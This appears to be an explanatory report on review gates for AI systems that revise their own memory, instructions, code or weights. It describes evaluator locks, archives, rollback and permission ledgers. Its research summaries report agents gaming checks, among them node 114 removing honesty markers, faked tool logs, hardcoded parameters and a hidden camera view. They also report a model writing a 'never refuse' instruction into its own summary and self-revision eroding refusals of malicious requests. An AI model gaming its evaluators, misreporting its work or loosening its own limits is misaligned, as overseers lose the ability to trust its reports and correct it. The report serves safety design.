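# Go/no-go gates for AI systems that can revise themselves

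## What a self-revision feature is and what a go/no-go gate decides

A self-revision feature lets an AI system alter its later behaviour by making lasting changes to its stored memory, instructions, code, settings or model weights (the numbers that training sets). A go/no-go gate is a decision point at which a named person or body reviews agreed evidence and either lets something proceed or stops it. Whoever runs a system with a self-revision feature needs at least two gates, one for switching the feature on and one for each change the system then proposes.

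Self-revising programs and go/no-go gates are both old ideas. Engineers have long split large projects into phases with a review between them, and launch teams poll their controllers for "go" or "no go" before a rocket launch. Programs that modify themselves go back at least to the 1980s. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) names EURISKO, a 1983 program that revised its own rules of thumb, as a forerunner. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) starts from Jürgen Schmidhuber's 1987 work and goes on to his 2003 Gödel Machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code only when it can prove mathematically that the rewrite raises its expected utility. That proof requirement is a very strict built-in gate. Nobody can supply such proofs for agents built on language models, so their builders use tests instead, and most of the difficulties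 with gates come from relying on tests rather than proofs.

The large AI developers' published policies mostly concern models that speed up AI research and the prospect of recursive self-improvement, a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Evidence about agents that edit themselves comes mostly from research papers, along with a few accounts by firms that use such agents with real customers. The definitions and examples below come from those papers and accounts and from product documentation, not from the developers' policies.

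### Lasting revisions and mere retries

Much of what people call self-correction in AI doesn't last. An agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools until it finishes a task) may draft a reply, criticise it and write a better one, but the improvement doesn't carry over to the next conversation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts methods by how long their effects last. A refined output disappears with the episode, a weight update made during use lasts for the session, and changes to the harness accumulate indefinitely. The harness is the software around the model: instructions, tools, memory, permissions and control code.

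*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) has a formula for what happens across episodes:

$$S_{k+1} \leftarrow U(S_k, \tau_k, F_k)$$

Here $S_k$ is the part of the system that can change (memories, tools, code), as it stands in episode $k$, and $U$ is the rule that updates it. $\tau_k$ is the record of what the agent did, and $F_k$ is the feedback it received, such as rewards or execution errors. If $S_{k+1}$ equals $S_k$, the agent has not revised itself, even if it retried and reflected at length.

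Wei and colleagues set two conditions. The system must use feedback from its own runs to build or choose revisions, and keep the machinery for making more of them, and a later run must load the result. People may supply the feedback and approve the change. Appending to a log or shortening a conversation by a fixed rule doesn't count. That exclusion seems a little too broad for a gate, since a log that later runs load into their prompts can steer them as surely as an edited instruction. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader starting point, which is any stored object that remains available after the event and can affect later reasoning or action. An operator deciding whether a function needs a gate should probably ask whether a later run will load what the function produces, and whether that can change what the run does.

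The definition also depends on what counts as the "self". *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) points out that a model altered by an outside trainer does not modify itself, but the model and its training machinery together may. This matters for the customer-service agent that Jiang, Lei and colleagues built for the food-delivery firm Keeta (*CARE*, 2026). An outside frontier model finds the agent's failures and drafts the repairs, and a person approves each release. The agent contributes its failed conversations and acts as its own teacher in training. For a gate, it is sensible to count the whole deployed system, including its update machinery, as the "self", because that is what the operator switches on.

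### What a system may be able to change

The parts that a self-revision feature can reach run, roughly, from the least to the most far-reaching.

Stored memory is the mildest form of self-revision. Wei and colleagues cite the memory functions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and GitHub's Copilot as ways to carry project conventions and user preferences into later sessions.

*Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployed support agent whose system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user's message) is produced by an evolutionary search. The search scores a population of candidate prompts on a dataset, keeps the best, and blends and mutates those to make the next generation. This loop typically runs once a week. Business rules stay outside the loop, and a prompt that breaks one is removed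 or given a score of zero.

A system that revises its skills or code changes what it can do. Wei and colleagues describe a demonstration with simulated office work in which the coding agent Codex wrote its own spreadsheet tools and kept them. On the first task, its tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but its running time rose by 54.9 per cent. Savings appeared from the second task on. Research systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine go further and rewrite the agent's own program.

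Permission settings determine what a system may do without asking, so a system that can edit them could expand its own permissions. Anthropic partly blocks this in Claude Code, a deployed product. In Claude Code's "auto" mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a settings file inside the project, where the agent can normally write, cannot turn on either that mode or the one that skips permission prompts. Anthropic also withholds automatic approval from writes to certain protected paths, except in sessions where the user has made the bypass available. However, a project file can still select the mode in which the agent edits files in its working folder without asking.

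Weights are harder to inspect than text files. Jiang and colleagues' agent at Keeta runs on a 31-billion-parameter model, which they retrained five times on the agent's own failures. The last round used only 280 repaired decisions.

A self-revision feature can also change the evaluator, which is the set of tests, graders and thresholds that determine whether a revision counts as an improvement. In *AskALCF* (2026), a support system for users of an American supercomputing centre, experts' corrections can lead to changes in the judge's instructions. Human reviewers approve every change that reaches production.

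The last kind of self-revision changes the procedure that produces the revisions. The only example here is from research. *Hyperagents* (2026) puts the agent that does the task and the agent that writes the revisions into one editable program, so the system can also rewrite how it makes later revisions.

The order is debatable. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) ranks assets such as memory and tools first, then the architecture that organises execution, then the model, because each reaches deeper into the implementation. Koch puts the criterion for judging revisions deepest, below the mechanism that makes them. There is a good case for this, because a new revision procedure still has to pass the old tests, but once the tests themselves are replaced, no earlier standard remains to check against. Depth also doesn't determine how dangerous a change is. In their safety survey, Chen and colleagues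 note that the same content can be harmless as passing context, unsafe as a persistent memory and critical once the system compiles it into a workflow rule.

### A support agent that rewrites its own instructions

In a hypothetical example, an online shop runs a support agent that answers customers, looks up orders and pays refunds, following an instruction file. Every night the agent reviews the cases it closed that day and rewrites the file based on them. Every rewrite must keep the rule that the agent refuses any refund above 200 dollars and passes the customer to a member of staff. This rule is part of the agent's refusal behaviour, which means the requests and actions it declines and the instructions or training that make it decline them.

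The rule could erode without anyone attacking the system and without any single edit looking outrageous. Customers who don't get their money back tend to give poor ratings (Jiang and colleagues list refund policy among the things that distort satisfaction scores), so a file rewritten to raise ratings may gradually gain exceptions, first for damaged goods, then for loyal customers.

| Component | In the shop's agent | A revision that would defeat the limit |
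|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Notes on customers and past cases | A note that one customer's refunds always go through |
| Instructions | The instruction file | An exception for loyal customers |
| Skills and code | The script that pays refunds | Splitting 300 dollars into two payments of 150 |
| Permission settings | The ceiling in the payment tool | A higher ceiling |
| Weights | The model itself | A general tendency to give way to insistent customers |
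| Evaluator | The test cases and the grader | Dropping the tests in which the right answer is a refusal |
| Revision procedure | The prompt that turns closed cases into edits | Learning only from cases with high ratings |

The shop can put a lock on any of these components, meaning a technical restriction that stops the system from changing the component, whatever it proposes. Anthropic distinguishes between instructions and permission rules in Claude Code. Instructions influence what the model attempts, while the software around the model enforces the permission rules, which no instruction can change. A payment limit written only in the instruction file is therefore not a lock, but one set in the payment tool is, provided the agent can't edit the tool.

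### The parts of a gate

A gate needs a question, evidence, a pass mark fixed beforehand, a decision owner, a default for when evidence is missing, and a way back. The rule by which Jiang and colleagues promote a retrained model has most of these. The question is whether the candidate may replace the deployed version. The evidence is a frozen test of 559 simulated cases, an inspection of the resulting conversations, and a live comparison with GPT-5.4, the model that served customers before. For the offline part they use a single score,

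$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[A + (100 - R)],$$

where $A$ is the percentage of simulated cases that the candidate handles correctly and $R$ the percentage of conversations with a confirmed fault. The candidate's score must at least equal that of the deployed version.

One experiment shows why the pass mark has to be set in advance. A rival training method produced a model with a fault rate of 1.88 per cent, slightly better than the promoted version's 1.97 per cent. But the model handled only 15.1 per cent of cases correctly, because it handed customers to a human in the first turn, which also left it little chance to make a fault. Anyone free to pick the measure after seeing the results could have made a case for that model. The live comparison is less strict. The promotion rule sets a number only for the offline score, and the first four versions each served part of the traffic while trailing GPT-5.4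 in customer satisfaction by 3.1 to 8.0 points.

The evidence has to concern what a revision does, because the reason a system gives for proposing it is a poor guide to its effect. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) analyzes six public runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which each edit responds to a particular failure, and finds no detectable tendency for the edits to repair that failure more than others. For a larger decision, the operator may present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

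The decision owner is the named person or body that must give approval and is responsible for the result. *CARE* uses the phrase "human approval", which is weaker because it means someone has to sign off but doesn't specify who is responsible afterwards.

When evidence is missing, the default should be no. Anthropic applies this rule to single actions in Claude Code, which blocks an action if the server that reviews it returns no verdict. In their simulated test, Jiang and colleagues likewise count a run as a failure if it ends without evidence of success.

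Rollback means restoring an earlier version after a bad revision. It depends on an archive of earlier versions, stored with their scores and ancestry, from which an operator can restore a system or build new versions. Wei and colleagues caution that recovery has to cover the skills, memories and caches that grew out of the bad revision as well as the revised file. They also caution that rollback undoes only effects inside the software. The shop can restore yesterday's instructions in seconds, but doing so does not recover the refunds it paid overnight.

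### Switching the feature on and accepting a revision

For the shop, the enabling gate decides whether the agent may rewrite its instruction file at all, and later perhaps whether it may also rewrite the refund script. The acceptance gate decides whether tonight's rewrite takes effect. To accept a rewrite, the shop has to know how one file performs, but to enable the feature, it has to know what the loop produces over many nights, whether the acceptance gate catches bad files, and whether rollback works.

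A self-revision feature can be unsound even if each revision was soundly accepted. Wei and colleagues derive a simple bound showing that if each revision may lose up to $\varepsilon$ on older tasks, the permitted losses add up. A team that tolerates a one-point loss each night on its old test cases could be thirty points down after a month, even though every revision passed. The team therefore has to revisit the decision to enable the feature from time to time, comparing the current version with the first one as well as with the previous night's.

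The firms describe acceptance gates in more detail than enabling gates. The nearest thing to evidence for an enabling gate is a two-week trial at LinkedIn, in which Wang and colleagues randomly assigned half the users to the self-revising workflow and half to the old handcrafted agent. Self-service rose by 9.0 percentage points for questions and 4.8 for cancellations. But the new workflow also retrieved help articles differently, so the trial can't show how much the self-revision contributed. These outcomes also measure only usefulness. In their safety survey, Chen and colleagues stress that evidence that an update works locally is not permission to reuse it more widely, so their model of the loop separates the usefulness score from the authorisation an update needs before the system commits it.

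A capability threshold serves a different purpose. It is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. It applies wherever the model runs, including in internal deployment (use inside the company that built the model, often before any public release). The shop's agent could be far below every such threshold and still lose its refund limit through a week of edits.

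Gradual rollout differs from an enabling gate, which changes what a system may alter rather than how many people use it. With ordinary software, the version that worked for the first five per cent of users is the one everyone else gets. With a nightly rewrite, the file everyone gets after a month may be thirty revisions away from the one those first users tried. To address this problem, LinkedIn's team tried new execution patterns on low-traffic workflows first, so that the revision mechanism and the signals used to judge it could mature before being applied to busy ones.

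## Locking the evaluator and the archive

In a self-revising system, the evaluator determines which revisions the system keeps, and the archive holds the versions it can build on or roll back to. The other safeguards depend on both. The evidence on them comes from research papers, a company's account of its own research, and a report on a working system built by an independent researcher, not from the large developers' policies on AI that speeds up AI research.

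### The argument for locking the evaluator

An acceptance gate keeps revisions that score well, so it will keep anything that raises the score, including a shortcut. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) adds that searching over many candidates amplifies shortcuts, because the search picks whichever candidate scores highest. When an ordinary agent cheats on a test, it spoils one result, but in a self-revising system the cheat becomes part of a stored version and later versions inherit it.

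A system that can edit its scorer can raise its score without getting better at anything. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) gives the example of a revision in which most edits are harmless but two lines overwrite the measured accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. This can happen even if the system isn't trying to cheat, because if enough edits touch the scorer, selection will favour the ones that raise the score. Systems often have this access because keeping grading scripts, tests and logs in the agent's own workspace makes the setup simpler.

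A system can also ruin its evaluator by mistake. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in simulated exploration. In one run, the agent saved its own program for judging whether an attempt had succeeded. Of the 699 later attempts that the program passed, 91 per cent had actually failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6 per cent, against 15.5 and 23.6 per cent for two sibling runs without the program. Three runs are too few to measure the effect, but the mechanism is clear enough. The judged outcomes determine which experience the agent keeps, so it was learning from failures labelled as successes.

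If both premises hold, the system must not be able to edit its scorer. Wei and colleagues define the process so that a candidate may rewrite the critics it uses while it works, but not the final assessment, which covers scoring, outcome checks and the records that determine the result. So the shop's support agent may write a checklist for its own replies, but it may not change the acceptance gate's test cases.

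A lock only protects against tampering, though. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* lists other ways for a score to rise without improvement, none of which requires write access: the objective may be wrong, the evaluator may make ordinary errors, or the system may exploit an existing mismatch.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that no gate that always reaches a verdict can accept every true improvement and nothing else, even when "better" only means that the candidate halts and outputs 1 on a fixed input. The proof builds a candidate that is an improvement exactly when the gate rejects it, so either verdict is wrong. A gate that checks only behaviour within a fixed computing budget avoids this problem because it can simulate every case. But the paper also constructs a chain of updates in which every step raises the score within that budget and lowers the true one.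 These cases are artificial, and I would not expect real systems to run into them often, but they show that a locked evaluator is not sufficient.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a research system that rewrites a coding agent's program while the underlying language model stays fixed. It starts with a single agent in its archive and then runs in a loop (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Darwin Gödel Machine*).

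The loop first picks parents from the archive, two at a time in the main experiment. Each agent's chance is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i},$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the share of test tasks that agent $i$ solves and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can still edit code. An agent that solves half the tasks starts with about ten times the weight of one that solves a fifth. Once it has nine working children, the two are roughly level. Every agent short of a perfect score keeps some chance of selection.

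Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one improvement, written as a software issue. The parent implements the proposal in its own code, and the result is a child.

The child then attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, in stages. It first gets 10 tasks to test whether it can still edit code, and 50 more if it can. If it solves over 40 per cent of these 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive, it gets another 140 for a more accurate score.

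Any child that runs and can still edit code enters the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The agents cannot change how parents are chosen or how the archive is maintained.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20 per cent. On the full version of Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around 22,000 dollars.

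Even here the evaluator was not fully protected, because the model that diagnosed failures saw the benchmark's private tests. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and revisions by hand and found no sign that agents had memorised answers. The gains also carried over to Polyglot, a benchmark that had played no part in the agent's selection, which is a better reason to believe them. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, against 14.2 per cent for the initial agent.

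### The run that defeated an honesty check

In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make the system more honest, because they had noticed that when its context grew very long, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as plain text without calling the tool. In one case it reported six passing tests that it had never run. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's account of the system it developed with a university laboratory, adds that these fake logs became part of the agent's context, so it later treated its changes as tested.

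To score honesty, Zhang and colleagues had the agent's program write special markers into the log whenever a tool ran. A checking function searched the model's own text for those markers, where any marker had to be an imitation. On each of three tasks, an agent could earn one point for a log without imitations, and then up to one more for using tools in every call. The researchers hid the checking function from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

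One version in the archive, node 96, scored 1.67 out of 2 by legitimate means. Its lineage had improved the logging of tool use and tried fixes such as deleting invented tool results from the output. Node 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after two revisions. It had removed the code that wrote the markers and replaced them with a differently formatted log, with a comment about using a "structured format". The check could then find no markers, but the underlying problem remained.

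Node 114 changed what the scorer read without editing the scorer itself. In a similar example from the paper on physical AI, a robot moves its camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view, which makes the success checker useless without altering it. A lock on the evaluator therefore has to cover its inputs, and software outside the agent should write any log that a score depends on. Hiding the checking functions made this kind of cheating less frequent but did not prevent it.

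The archive held every version with its parent and its changes, and according to Sakana AI, this record let the team catch the cheat quickly. They could look at the revision just before the perfect score and read the few lines that had changed. But a perfect score after two revisions is also conspicuous, and a cheat worth two or three points might have gone unnoticed for a long time.

A later audit by Wang and colleagues suggests that such things did happen. They had a language model, GPT 5.6 Luna, review the public records of several self-improving research systems for edits that compromise how a version runs or how the system scores, selects, records or passes on that version. The model reported at least one such edit in 63.1 per cent of iterations of the Darwin Gödel Machine, 73.6 per cent of iterations of Hyperagents, the system with an editable revision procedure, and 18.3 per cent of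 iterations of AFlow, which searches over workflows. These edits often persisted in the best agent's lineage.

I would treat these percentages as upper estimates. The auditor produced them without confirmed labels. In a test with planted edits, it found about 75 per cent of the bad ones but also flagged about 6 per cent of the harmless ones, and a real revision contains many edits that could set off a false alarm. The definition is also broad. It ignores intent and whether the edit raised the score, so even a sloppy record of which version produced a result can count. Even so, the findings are in tension with the developers' own reviews, which found that, apart from the cheating they documented, the modifications focused on coding ability.

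### The Infinity Machine

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a more recent design with a stricter boundary. It is a research agent that works on problems whose answers a program can check. Its task agents search for solutions, and a "meta agent" proposes revisions to the system itself. The system may revise only the part Ganesan calls the genome: prompts, tools, skills, a playbook of lessons, and the meta agent's own procedure. A separate part that it may not revise, the kernel, holds everything that would let the system change its own grade: the scorers, the acceptance gate, the archive and the budget controls.

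The agents work in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments, with the network off by default. Ganesan never mounts the kernel's code, the scorers, the private tests or the credentials there, so the agents can't read or edit them. The agents see a public score, but where a task has hidden data, a private set of tests determines the score that counts. The kernel records tool calls itself, so an agent can't use node 114's trick on the log. It also scores each solution in a separate sandbox.

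When the meta agent proposes a revision, the kernel rejects it outright if it changes a kernel-owned file, anything outside the genome, or more than 12 files. Otherwise, the kernel compares the revised system with the current one on two sets of tasks. The score, which runs from 0 to 1, may not fall by more than 0.03 on either set, and the revised system may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel holds the revision for human review.

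Holding back revisions with large gains is a good idea, because a sudden jump in score is at least as likely to come from a broken scorer as from a very good edit. But the rule can't trigger when the current score is already close to the maximum. In Ganesan's one full trial of the gate, the current system scored 0.927 on one set of tasks and 1.000 on the other, so no revision could have gained the 0.3 needed to trigger the rule. The rule would also miss a series of small gains from gaming the evaluation.

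The most instructive fault Ganesan reports arose in a mode where an agent writes the scorer for a new problem and other checks replace human approval. The problem was to find the shortest sorting network for 31 inputs. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any input in order, and the record was 180 comparisons. The agent entered the scoring range backwards, so a network with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, the record scored 0.455, and a record-breaking 179 would have scored 0.364. The checks missed the error because they tested whether the scorer accepted valid networks and rejected invalid ones, but not whether it gave shorter networks higher scores. No agent happened to exploit the mistake, but the kernel was protecting a scorer that rewarded worse networks.

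The agents also gamed lenient scorers four times, usually within one iteration. In a contest for the smallest neural network that can add ten-digit numbers, an agent turned four of the network's parameters, the numbers it learns, into constants in the code so that they no longer counted toward its size, and "reached one parameter" in two and a half minutes. In the main campaigns, 39 of 104 recorded runs beat the solution they started from, and eight of these owed their gain wholly or partly to a scorer that Ganesan later fixed. In two of the four cases, the agents had described the exploit in their own reports before anyone saw it in the scores, so reading those reports is an easy safeguard.

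All these incidents concern solutions to tasks rather than revisions of the system. Only one revision that the system had derived from its own experience reached the gate. It raised the score from 0.927 to 0.944 on the first set of tasks but cost 2.02 times as much, so the gate rejected it. The design therefore shows how to build the boundary, but the boundary has hardly been tested against a system that revises itself hundreds of times. Ganesan saw no attempt to read hidden tests or escape a sandbox, but did not systematically search the records for them.

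### The objection that a frozen evaluator goes stale

A locked evaluator gets worse over time, partly because conditions change. If the shop starts selling concert tickets, test cases about damaged shoes will not show whether the agent handles cancelled concerts correctly.

Scores can also reach their maximum. When Ganesan had agents redesign part of a chip, a design got the maximum score if it used half the original energy or less. Both agents in the first round immediately cut energy use by more than half. Later agents could not raise the score, and one returned its starting design unchanged.

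Overfitting is the most serious problem, and it occurs even if nobody sees the tests. Suppose 100 revisions would each handle exactly half of all possible cases, and the gate keeps the one that does best on 50 hidden cases. By luck alone, the winner will typically score about 67 per cent. If the gate uses the same 50 cases again the next night, it builds on that luck. Wei and colleagues warn that neither secrecy nor a correction for the number of comparisons removes this dependence on the reused cases. They recommend fresh test cases for each round, or statistical methods designed for reused data. They also cite research on whether gains survive slight changes to the test conditions. Such checks could give an early warning of overfitting.

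Public benchmarks also become less reliable once they enter models' training data. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2025 that this had probably already happened with SWE-bench and the models they used.

The objection is right that evaluators must change, but that doesn't mean the system under test should change them. A defender of self-revised evaluators could reply, with some merit, that people are slow and make mistakes too. Ganesan reversed the scoring range on the chip task by hand, the same mistake the agent later made. Tencent's Hyra, a comparable research system, lets its evaluator evolve.

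If a new evaluator helped select the outcomes on which the operator tests it, it will look good on them whatever its merits. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* concludes that a new evaluator needs a "protected success evaluation", a source of judgments that the update cannot also rewrite and that still bears on the failure in question. When people make mistakes in changing an evaluator, someone can check their work against such a source, but this check is lost if a system controls both the evaluator and the source.

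### Replacing an evaluator by a separate route

The operator can prevent the system from changing the evaluator and still replace the evaluator through a separate gate. The evaluator's designers may use the system's suggestions, but a person outside the loop approves the change.

The operator first freezes a set of candidates, which should include the current version, some older ones and a few known to be bad. They then score every candidate with the old evaluator, the new evaluator and a protected reference. The candidates don't change, so any difference between a candidate's scores (beyond the noise of repeated runs) must come from the evaluators. For a robot, the reference may combine held-out physical trials with measurements that the system can't overwrite. For the shop, it could be staff who read a sealed sample of conversations and judge how many the agent handled correctly.

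The figures below are invented, but they show why bad candidates belong in the set.

| Frozen instruction file | Old evaluator | New evaluator | Staff review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current file | 82 | 81 | 81 |
| File from a month ago | 78 | 74 | 75 |
| File that passes every customer to staff | 55 | 51 | 52 |
| File with a planted refund exception for loyal customers | 45 | 88 | 40 |

On the first three files, the new evaluator is within a point of the staff's judgment, while the old one is up to three points off. A shop that compared only those three files would have approved the change. The planted file shows that the new evaluator rewards weakening the refund limit, which the shop wants to prevent, perhaps because it gives customer ratings too much weight. Past cheats also make good test candidates because they can expose this kind of flaw, so an archive that contains something like node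 114 is useful here.

Ganesan's search for new planets in telescope data came close to this procedure. Ganesan rewrote the program that judges the agents' claims four times, twice because agents had found loopholes. The final version accepts 47 of 60 known objects in one set and 30 of 49 in another, and none of 80 random fake claims. It is therefore unlikely to accept a false claim, but it misses many real objects. These figures cover only the final version, and a comparison with the old evaluator would show how earlier versions would have done on the same claims.

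The reference and the approvals must also be actually independent. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, describe a candidate that collects approvals from several certifiers with different names, all of which it controls. They require the gate to identify who ultimately controls each source of evidence. If three grading models all read an instruction file that the agent can edit, they amount to a single grader controlled by the agent.

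Scores from before and after a change of evaluator aren't directly comparable. Suppose an archive like the Darwin Gödel Machine's holds two equally good agents, one scored at 45 per cent by the old evaluator and the other at 55 per cent by a more generous new one. Under the formula for choosing parents, the second is about 65 per cent more likely to be chosen. The operator therefore has to rescore the archive or keep the two sets of scores apart. Ganesan's kernel makes rescoring less work because it stores the raw output of each check and computes scores on demand, so the operator can correct a scoring range without rerunning the checks.

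### What damage to the archive does to later versions

When Zhang and colleagues ran their system without an archive, each agent built only on the latest working version, and the best result on SWE-bench was 23 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the full run. In the full run, the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents. A system that could delete its weak versions might therefore delete the ancestors of its best ones. It could also delete the version that the operator would want to restore, or the one that shows where a fault began.

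Rewriting an archive entry is harder to notice. If someone changed an agent's recorded score from 20 to 90 per cent, its weight in the choice of parents would rise about twentyfold, and its descendants would crowd out better agents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a successor design, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, whose search follows a measure defined on clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. A false record of which agent descends from which would misdirect the search there even if every score were correct.

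Contamination can pass from one version to the next even when the archive's records are accurate. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno with the Hyperagents system. They added benchmark tasks involving self-signed certificates, which programs normally reject because no independent party vouches for them. In response, the part of the system that writes revisions added a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on new, harmless tasks. Further evolution on a clean benchmark did not remove the instruction. To remove this kind of contamination, an operator has to find where it entered, return to a version from before that point, and stop the contaminated branch from producing new versions.

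The archive should be an append-only record, in which software can add entries but can't change or remove old ones. Corrections are added as new entries, and the mistakes stay on record. For each version, the archive should hold the parent, the exact changes, the scores, the version of the evaluator that gave them, and the name of whoever approved it. The system being revised must not write these entries, because an append-only log can still contain false statements, such as reports of tests that never ran.

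If the archive keeps everything, a contaminated version stays in the record, so the operator needs a way to mark it as barred from selection. Pu and colleagues also warn that stored interactions can expose private information. The shop could keep customers' messages separately, where it can delete them, and put only references to them in the permanent record.

A record also helps only if someone examines it, and people can't read hundreds of revisions closely. The tests by Wang and colleagues suggest that language models can do part of this work. In the harder task, which gave the auditor no hint about where to look, Claude Opus 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol caught about 84 and 87 per cent of the planted edits and raised false alarms on a little over 9 per cent of the harmless ones. That is accurate enough for deciding which revisions a person reads first, but not for replacing the lock, because a system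 that keeps proposing revisions gets many chances to tamper in a way that auditors miss.

### Rollback outside the system

Rollback doesn't recover refunds that the shop has already paid, and Zhu and Wang's guarantees explicitly exclude reversing completed physical outcomes. The only reliable protection is to have someone check irreversible actions before they happen. In the Infinity Machine, agents can't publish anything, and Ganesan personally made every deposit and submission. The shop could hold the refunds from a newly rewritten file for a few hours and pay them after someone has checked the first conversations. Customers would wait longer, but the shop could then cancel the refunds if it rolled the file back.

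### Old permissions in restored versions and copies

Rollback can also bring back powers that the operator had taken away. Suppose the shop lets its agent pay out 5,000 dollars in refunds a day, and by the afternoon the agent has paid 4,000. Staff notice a bad rewrite and restore the whole system from the previous night's backup. If the backup includes the day's refund counter, the counter returns to zero and the agent can pay another 5,000. If the shop withdrew the agent's access to customers' addresses on Monday, restoring Sunday's version may also restore that access.

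Copies can also undermine an operator's limits. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that may spend 100 units and is replaced by two slightly different successors. Each successor passes its own check and inherits the same limit, so together they can spend 200. The same problem can arise when an operator runs two versions of a support agent live to compare them. Copies can combine different permissions too. If one may read confidential data and the other may send data outside, together they can leak data that neither could leak alone. A copy that was offline when the operator withdrew a permission may come back and still try to use it.

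Their remedy is to separate the content of a version from its authority. Each time a version goes into service, it counts as a new generation with a new number and a new grant of permissions, even if its files are identical to those of another version. A ledger outside the agents tracks what each generation may do and how much of the shared budget is left. When one version splits into two, they divide the remaining budget between them. When a new version replaces an old one, the ledger retires the old one and activates the new one in a single step, so that a crash can't leave both running. A restored version gets a new number and doesn't get back money already spent. If the operator withdraws a permission from one version, every descendant whose permission depends on that grant loses it too, unless someone issues a new grant from an independent source.

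Zhu and Wang prove that these rules conserve authority under stated assumptions. The hardest assumption to meet in practice is that every action that matters passes through a checkpoint that consults the ledger. If the shop's agent can reach the payment provider without passing through the checkpoint, the ledger's totals will be wrong. Their prototype gave the expected answer for all 32 prepared decisions in two software set-ups. They also ran the same decisions around a real edit from the Darwin Gödel Machine. These results are evidence that the rules work as designed on cases that Zhu and Wang chose themselves. The prototype does not authenticate the program making a request, and a shop would have to add authentication before relying on such a ledger with real money.

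## Withholding changes to refusal behaviour and permissions

A permissions ledger can stop an agent from spending money it isn't authorised to spend, but it can't make the agent refuse a bad request that its permissions allow. The shop's agent may pay refunds, so only its refusal behaviour keeps it from paying a customer whose claim makes no sense. An agent's revisions to itself can make it stop refusing requests it once refused, even if nobody attacks it or edits a rule. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from research papers on self-editing agents, not from developers' policies on AI that speeds up AI research.

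### How an agent loses refusals without an attacker

Memory is one way an agent can come to refuse less often. Suppose the shop's agent stores the cases that ended well and looks up similar ones when a new customer writes. A refused refund rarely earns a high rating, so the agent mostly stores cases in which it did something for the customer. After some weeks, it will nearly always find a precedent for paying.

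An agent can also remove a limit on its behaviour while shortening its instructions. Long instructions cost money on every call, so an agent that revises its file for efficiency will cut lines that don't seem to help. The 200-dollar limit only matters when someone asks for more. If the acceptance gate's tests include no such conversation, deleting the limit lowers the cost without changing the score.

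Summaries carry a similar risk, because an agent on a long task reads its own summary as it continues. Tom's Hardware's *Unreleased OpenAI Astra model added terrifying rogue additional instructions to its remit* describes a case that OpenAI disclosed from its own testing. While summarising its progress on a coding task, a model added an unrelated instruction never to refuse unless it "genuinely" chose to. According to OpenAI, the model then continued working without mentioning the instruction or observably changing its behaviour. The case is evidence that such text can appear in a summary, but not that it weakens refusals.

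The third route is retraining. Developers usually teach refusals late in training, using examples chosen for that purpose. A model that trains on its own solutions to coding tasks gets no such examples, and its reward doesn't fall if it loses its refusal behaviour. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, suspect that safety training of this kind is shallow and therefore easy to erode.

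### The misevolution study

Shao and colleagues call self-revision that goes wrong in unintended ways "misevolution". They tested revisions to a model's weights, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which a system calls models and combines their answers).

Their best-known result concerns memory. They ran a coding agent called SE-Agent, using the model Qwen3-Coder-480B, on real software problems for three rounds, distilling strategies from its attempts. They then gave it the 160 requests for malicious code in the RedCode-Gen benchmark, with and without those strategies in its context. The agent refused 159 requests (99.4 per cent) without the strategies and 87 (54.4 per cent) with them, although the model's weights were the same in both conditions. The share of requests that succeeded rose by less than the refusal rate fell, from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, because many of the agent's additional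 attempts failed.

The table shows the results for which Shao and colleagues report rates before the revision, after it, and after an attempted fix.

| What the system revised | Measure (per cent) | Before | After | With the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of coding strategies | Refuses malicious requests | 99.4 | 54.4 | 66.9 |
| Memory of coding strategies | Malicious requests succeed | 0.6 | 20.6 | 13.1 |
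| Coding workflow | Refuses malicious requests | 36.3 | 5.6 | 13.1 |
| Coding workflow | Malicious requests succeed | 54.4 | 83.1 | 77.5 |
| Memory of past ratings | Acts against the user's or the business's interests | 0 | 71.8 | 51.4 |

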